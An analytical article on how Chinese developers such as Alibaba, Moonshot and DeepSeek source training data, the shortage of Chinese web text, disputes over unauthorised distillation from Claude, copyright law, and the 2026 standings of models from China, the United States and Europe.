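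Alibaba has become less open. In 2025 it reported training Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, including textbooks generated by earlier Qwen models and text extracted from PDF files. For Qwen3.5, it mentions only "trillions" of tokens of text, images, video and other material. Alibaba trained Qwen3.5 on considerably more data than the model's predecessor and filtered it more strictly, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's free Qwen3.5*. In November 2026 the company launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its parameters (Stan 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*).

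Moonshot trained its 2025 model on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to *Kimi K2* (2025), and then used a large system to generate synthetic examples of agents at work. It also had a language model rewrite reliable texts in different styles. In one test, a model trained on ten rewritten versions of each text answered about 29 percent of factual questions correctly, compared with 24 percent for a model trained on the original ten times. For the next version, *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes further training on about 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images. Moonshot explained how it collected the data for Kimi K3, released in July 2026, but did not publish the datasets, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*.

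| Model | Size of main corpus | Disclosed contents | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | More than 32 trillion tokens | Web pages, code, mathematics, long documents, licensed data | Names of sources and suppliers, share of each language |
| Qwen3.5 | "Trillions" of tokens | Multilingual text, images, video, science and reasoning data | Exact size, sources, proportions |
| Kimi K2 | 15.5 trillion tokens | Web text, code, mathematics, reference material | Full list of sources, share of each language |

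None of the three companies gives the share of Chinese text in these models' training data. DeepSeek did report in 2024 that the corpus for its V2 model had about 12 percent more Chinese tokens than English ones.

### Street video and government files

Street footage is almost useless to a model that learns only from text. Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 also process images and could learn something about traffic or crowds from street video. But a fixed camera records almost the same scene all day, without any description. Web videos show far more varied scenes, often with speech, titles or captions that describe them.

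Much of the text in administrative records is repetitive. A residence register with 10 million entries repeats one form 10 million times with different names, dates and addresses. A model learns the form after a few examples, and the remaining entries could only teach it private facts that the developer does not want it to repeat. DeepSeek removes mass-produced and templated pages from its web data because too many of them can make a model worse.

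Some government records contain knowledge that is scarce on the web. Court judgments connect the facts of a case to a legal result, and hospital files connect symptoms to later diagnoses. Police reports could help train software that drafts reports or finds links between burglaries. A power station's records show what its machines did before they failed. These records are much more useful for training a specialised model than a general chatbot.

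In 2021 researchers at Tsinghua University trained Lawformer, a language model for legal work, on almost 23 million judgments that Chinese courts had published online. It outperformed comparable models on several legal tasks, including finding similar cases. Foreign researchers could also read the courts' website, so Lawformer did not depend on privileged access. The courts added almost 15 million judgments to the site in 2021 but only about 5 million in 2023.

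Alibaba's research arm and several hospitals published stronger results for PANDA, an image model that looks for pancreatic cancer on CT scans. They trained it on scans of 3,208 patients from one public institution in Shanghai, whose records fall under the broad Chinese definition of public data. In a trial with 20,530 patients, described in Nature Medicine in 2023, PANDA detected 92.9 percent of pancreatic lesions and gave a false alarm for 0.1 percent of patients without one.

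PANDA depended much more on the quality of its records than on their number. Its training set had less than 0.5% as many patients as the American veterans' dataset that DeepMind used. A European or American hospital could assemble a few thousand de-identified scans under existing law, so PANDA is evidence that hospital data is valuable, but not that China's political system provides a unique advantage.

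### The shortage of Chinese text

Chinese developers have less high-quality public text in their own language than China's population would suggest. China has almost a fifth of the world's internet users. According to the survey firm W3Techs, 1.3 percent of the world's websites were in Chinese in 2024, down from 4.3 percent in 2013. The survey counts websites rather than words, however, and misses most of what people write inside apps.

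Collections of web text give a better measure. *TokEval* (2026) examines 30 languages in FineWeb2, a public dataset for training models on languages other than English. Chinese makes up 11.8 percent of the data for these languages by storage size, and Russian 32.9 percent. Part of the difference arises because Russian text takes up almost twice as much space as Chinese text with the same meaning. Even after adjusting for this, the dataset contains less Chinese than Russian, although Russian has only about a fifth as many speakers.

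Companies keep much of the missing text from one another. Alibaba's shopping site Taobao has blocked the crawler of the search company Baidu since 2008. Many Chinese writers publish on WeChat, whose owner, Tencent, develops its own AI models. In August 2024 the academic database CNKI told Metaso, an AI search company, to stop showing CNKI's papers in search results. That same month, Baidu blocked Google and Microsoft's Bing from its online encyclopedia. Chinese developers may therefore find it easier to collect English web pages than articles from a domestic rival.

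Content rules further reduce the Chinese text available for training. The June 2026 plan that Jiang describes includes state-backed datasets, but they are for particular industries and would help models less with general writing.

Developers can make up for part of the shortage of Chinese text with English. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes an open model for mathematics and web search that was trained mainly on English web pages, with a controlled amount of Chinese. Relying on English does little harm in technical subjects, because a proof or a computer program works the same way in both languages. English pages are a much poorer substitute on Chinese local history, regional slang or the practice of a provincial court. A determined developer can also still find a great deal of Chinese text, as DeepSeek did for its V2 corpus.

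### Training on the output of American models

American companies and agencies accuse Chinese developers of also taking data from American models through distillation, in which a developer puts questions to a strong model and trains another model on the answers. The method is common and often uncontroversial. DeepSeek, for instance, first trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding. It then had a single model write answers and adjusted that model's word predictions towards those of the specialists.

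The dispute concerns distillation without the owner's permission. In February 2026 Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. On 8 September the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, of targeting several American models since at least late 2024. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* gives figures that Anthropic published the same month:

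| Developer | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | More than 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | More than 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

These numbers are small for a training corpus, although they are large for a customer. If each of the exchanges attributed to Alibaba produced 1,000 tokens, the total would be about 151 billion, less than half a percent of DeepSeek-V4's corpus. Distilled answers would be most useful in the later stages of training, when far fewer good examples can teach a model to solve problems or use tools.

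The three agencies went further and called distillation "the core — not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026). Counts of exchanges cannot establish that, because they do not show which answers a developer kept or how much worse its model would have been without them. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, but the volume it reports would be hard to explain as ordinary testing.

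China's commerce ministry called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound". Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, told the state-run Global Times that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic wants to hold back Chinese competitors (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). His first point is true but does not answer the charge of fraudulent accounts. The three companies accused in February had not replied publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

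DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the charge in a paper in Nature in September 2025. It denied deliberately including synthetic data in the main training of V3, but acknowledged that the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 could have learned from them indirectly. Any developer that collects recent web pages has the same problem.

Anthropic says the accounts broke its terms of service and its ban on use from China. A copyright claim would be weaker than one based on these alleged breaches, because American law does not protect text that a machine wrote without human authorship.

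In 2023, the founder of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, reportedly forbade its researchers to distil rivals' models and accepted that progress would be slower (Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). The company went on to build Doubao, one of China's most popular chatbots. ByteDance is only a partial comparison, but its experience suggests that distillation saves a developer time without being essential.

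Better evidence of how much the accused companies depend on Claude may come soon. In October 2026 Anthropic reported early results showing that new safeguards reduced the data distillers could collect by 90 to 99 percent. If the companies depend heavily on Claude, their next models should fall further behind, unless they switch to another American model. In any case, training on answers from these models would be help from American companies, not from the Chinese state.

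### The argument American companies make to their government

In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that if Chinese developers had unrestricted access to data while American ones lost the right to train on copyrighted works, "the race for AI is effectively over". It asked the government to protect that right and to share more of the data it holds. In a submission that month, Google also asked for privacy laws to exempt publicly available information.

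The argument combines copyright law, which protects authors and publishers against copying, with privacy law, which protects the people whom data describe. Copying a novel can infringe copyright even if the novel contains no personal information, and sharing a list of patients can violate privacy law even if nobody owns a copyright in the list. OpenAI's warning was mainly about copyright, so the examples of police cameras and hospital files do little to support it.

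Chinese copyright law is not clearly more permissive on paper. It lists the uses that need no permission, and commercial AI training is not among them. The 2023 measures on generative AI also require developers to respect intellectual property. But Chinese companies seem to risk less in practice. In February 2024, a Guangzhou court held an AI company liable for producing pictures of the Japanese superhero Ultraman and ordered it to pay 10,000 yuan (about $1,400). The case concerned a model's output, not its training, but such a small sum would do little to deter a large developer.

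American law has been more favourable to developers than the warning implied, though also more expensive. The main question is whether training counts as fair use, an exception that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Trial judges gave three different answers in 2025:

- In February, Judge Stephanos Bibas rejected the defence for Ross Intelligence, which had used Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to build a competing search tool. Ross's product was not a generative model.
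- In June, Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not.
- Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had not shown that its model harmed the market for their books. He added that such training would be unlawful in many other cases.

These rulings do not bind other judges, and neither Congress nor the Supreme Court has settled the question. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion over the pirated books, about $3,000 for each work. Developers in both countries have used pirate libraries. DeepSeek wrote in a 2024 paper that it had taken e-books from one of them, Anna's Archive, to train a model that reads documents. American companies could find the same books, so the Chinese advantage is a lower risk of an expensive lawsuit.

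American developers often face fewer privacy constraints than Chinese developers, because the United States has no general federal equivalent of the PIPL. The GDPR also constrains European developers, but it does not apply to an American company training on Americans' public posts.

Chinese companies have one advantage in access to text because they can collect the open English-language web much as American companies do, while American developers have trouble getting material from Chinese apps. Weakening American copyright or privacy law would not remove this advantage.

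OpenAI's prediction may still come true, because a future ruling could make training on books and news much more expensive in the United States. Even then, the country would have options other than free copying or defeat by China. Congress could require licences at a fixed price, or developers could buy the works they most need.

### Current Chinese, American and European models

American models still lead. In November 2026 the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Neon third. The best models whose parameters anyone can download are Chinese, and they are some months behind the leading American models.

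Chinese developers also judge their own models to be behind the leading ones. DeepSeek estimated in its V4 report that its model's reasoning was about three to six months behind that of the leading models. *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Moonshot's model trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall but beats every other model in the company's tests. The American developers of those two models have since released stronger ones.

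Alibaba claims a smaller gap in coding. It said Qwen4-Max ranked near the top of coding tests and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Anthropic had released a newer version, Fable 5.2, a week earlier. Companies also choose which tests to advertise, and a coding score is weak evidence of what a model knows about medicine or history.

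Europe trails both the United States and China. Its best-known developer, Mistral in Paris, released the weights of its trillion-parameter model Large 4 in October 2026, but the strongest Chinese models still outperform it. Looser access to government data cannot explain this ranking. The United States leads without a Chinese-style data programme, and Europe is last even though Mistral can collect most of the same web pages as its American and Chinese competitors.

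### Chips, talent and money

A shortage of chips constrains Chinese developers more than a shortage of general training data. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the American embargo on advanced chips, not money. Alibaba is training its next Qwen model on chips it designed itself. Its chief executive, Wu Yongming, told investors that more capacity in 2027 and 2028 would make the pace of new models "more controllable" (Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026)).

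Talent helps explain why the gap is nevertheless small. In a sample of authors at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, a leading machine learning conference, the Carnegie Endowment found that 41 percent worked in China and 34 percent in the United States. Publishing a paper is different from building a top model, but Chinese engineers have also made training much more efficient. Moonshot estimates that K3 improved about 2.5 times as much as K2 for a given amount of computing. It credits changes to the model's design, better training methods and better data. A company's engineers can choose and prepare data well without help from the police or a ministry.

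American companies have far more money than Chinese ones. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together invested about $410 billion in 2025, much of it in data centres. Alibaba said that year it would spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud computing over three years. Money alone does not guarantee a good model, as Meta found with Llama 4, but it pays for chips, licensed text and people to write training examples. A rich American developer can therefore make up for missing data more easily than a Chinese developer can make up for missing chips.
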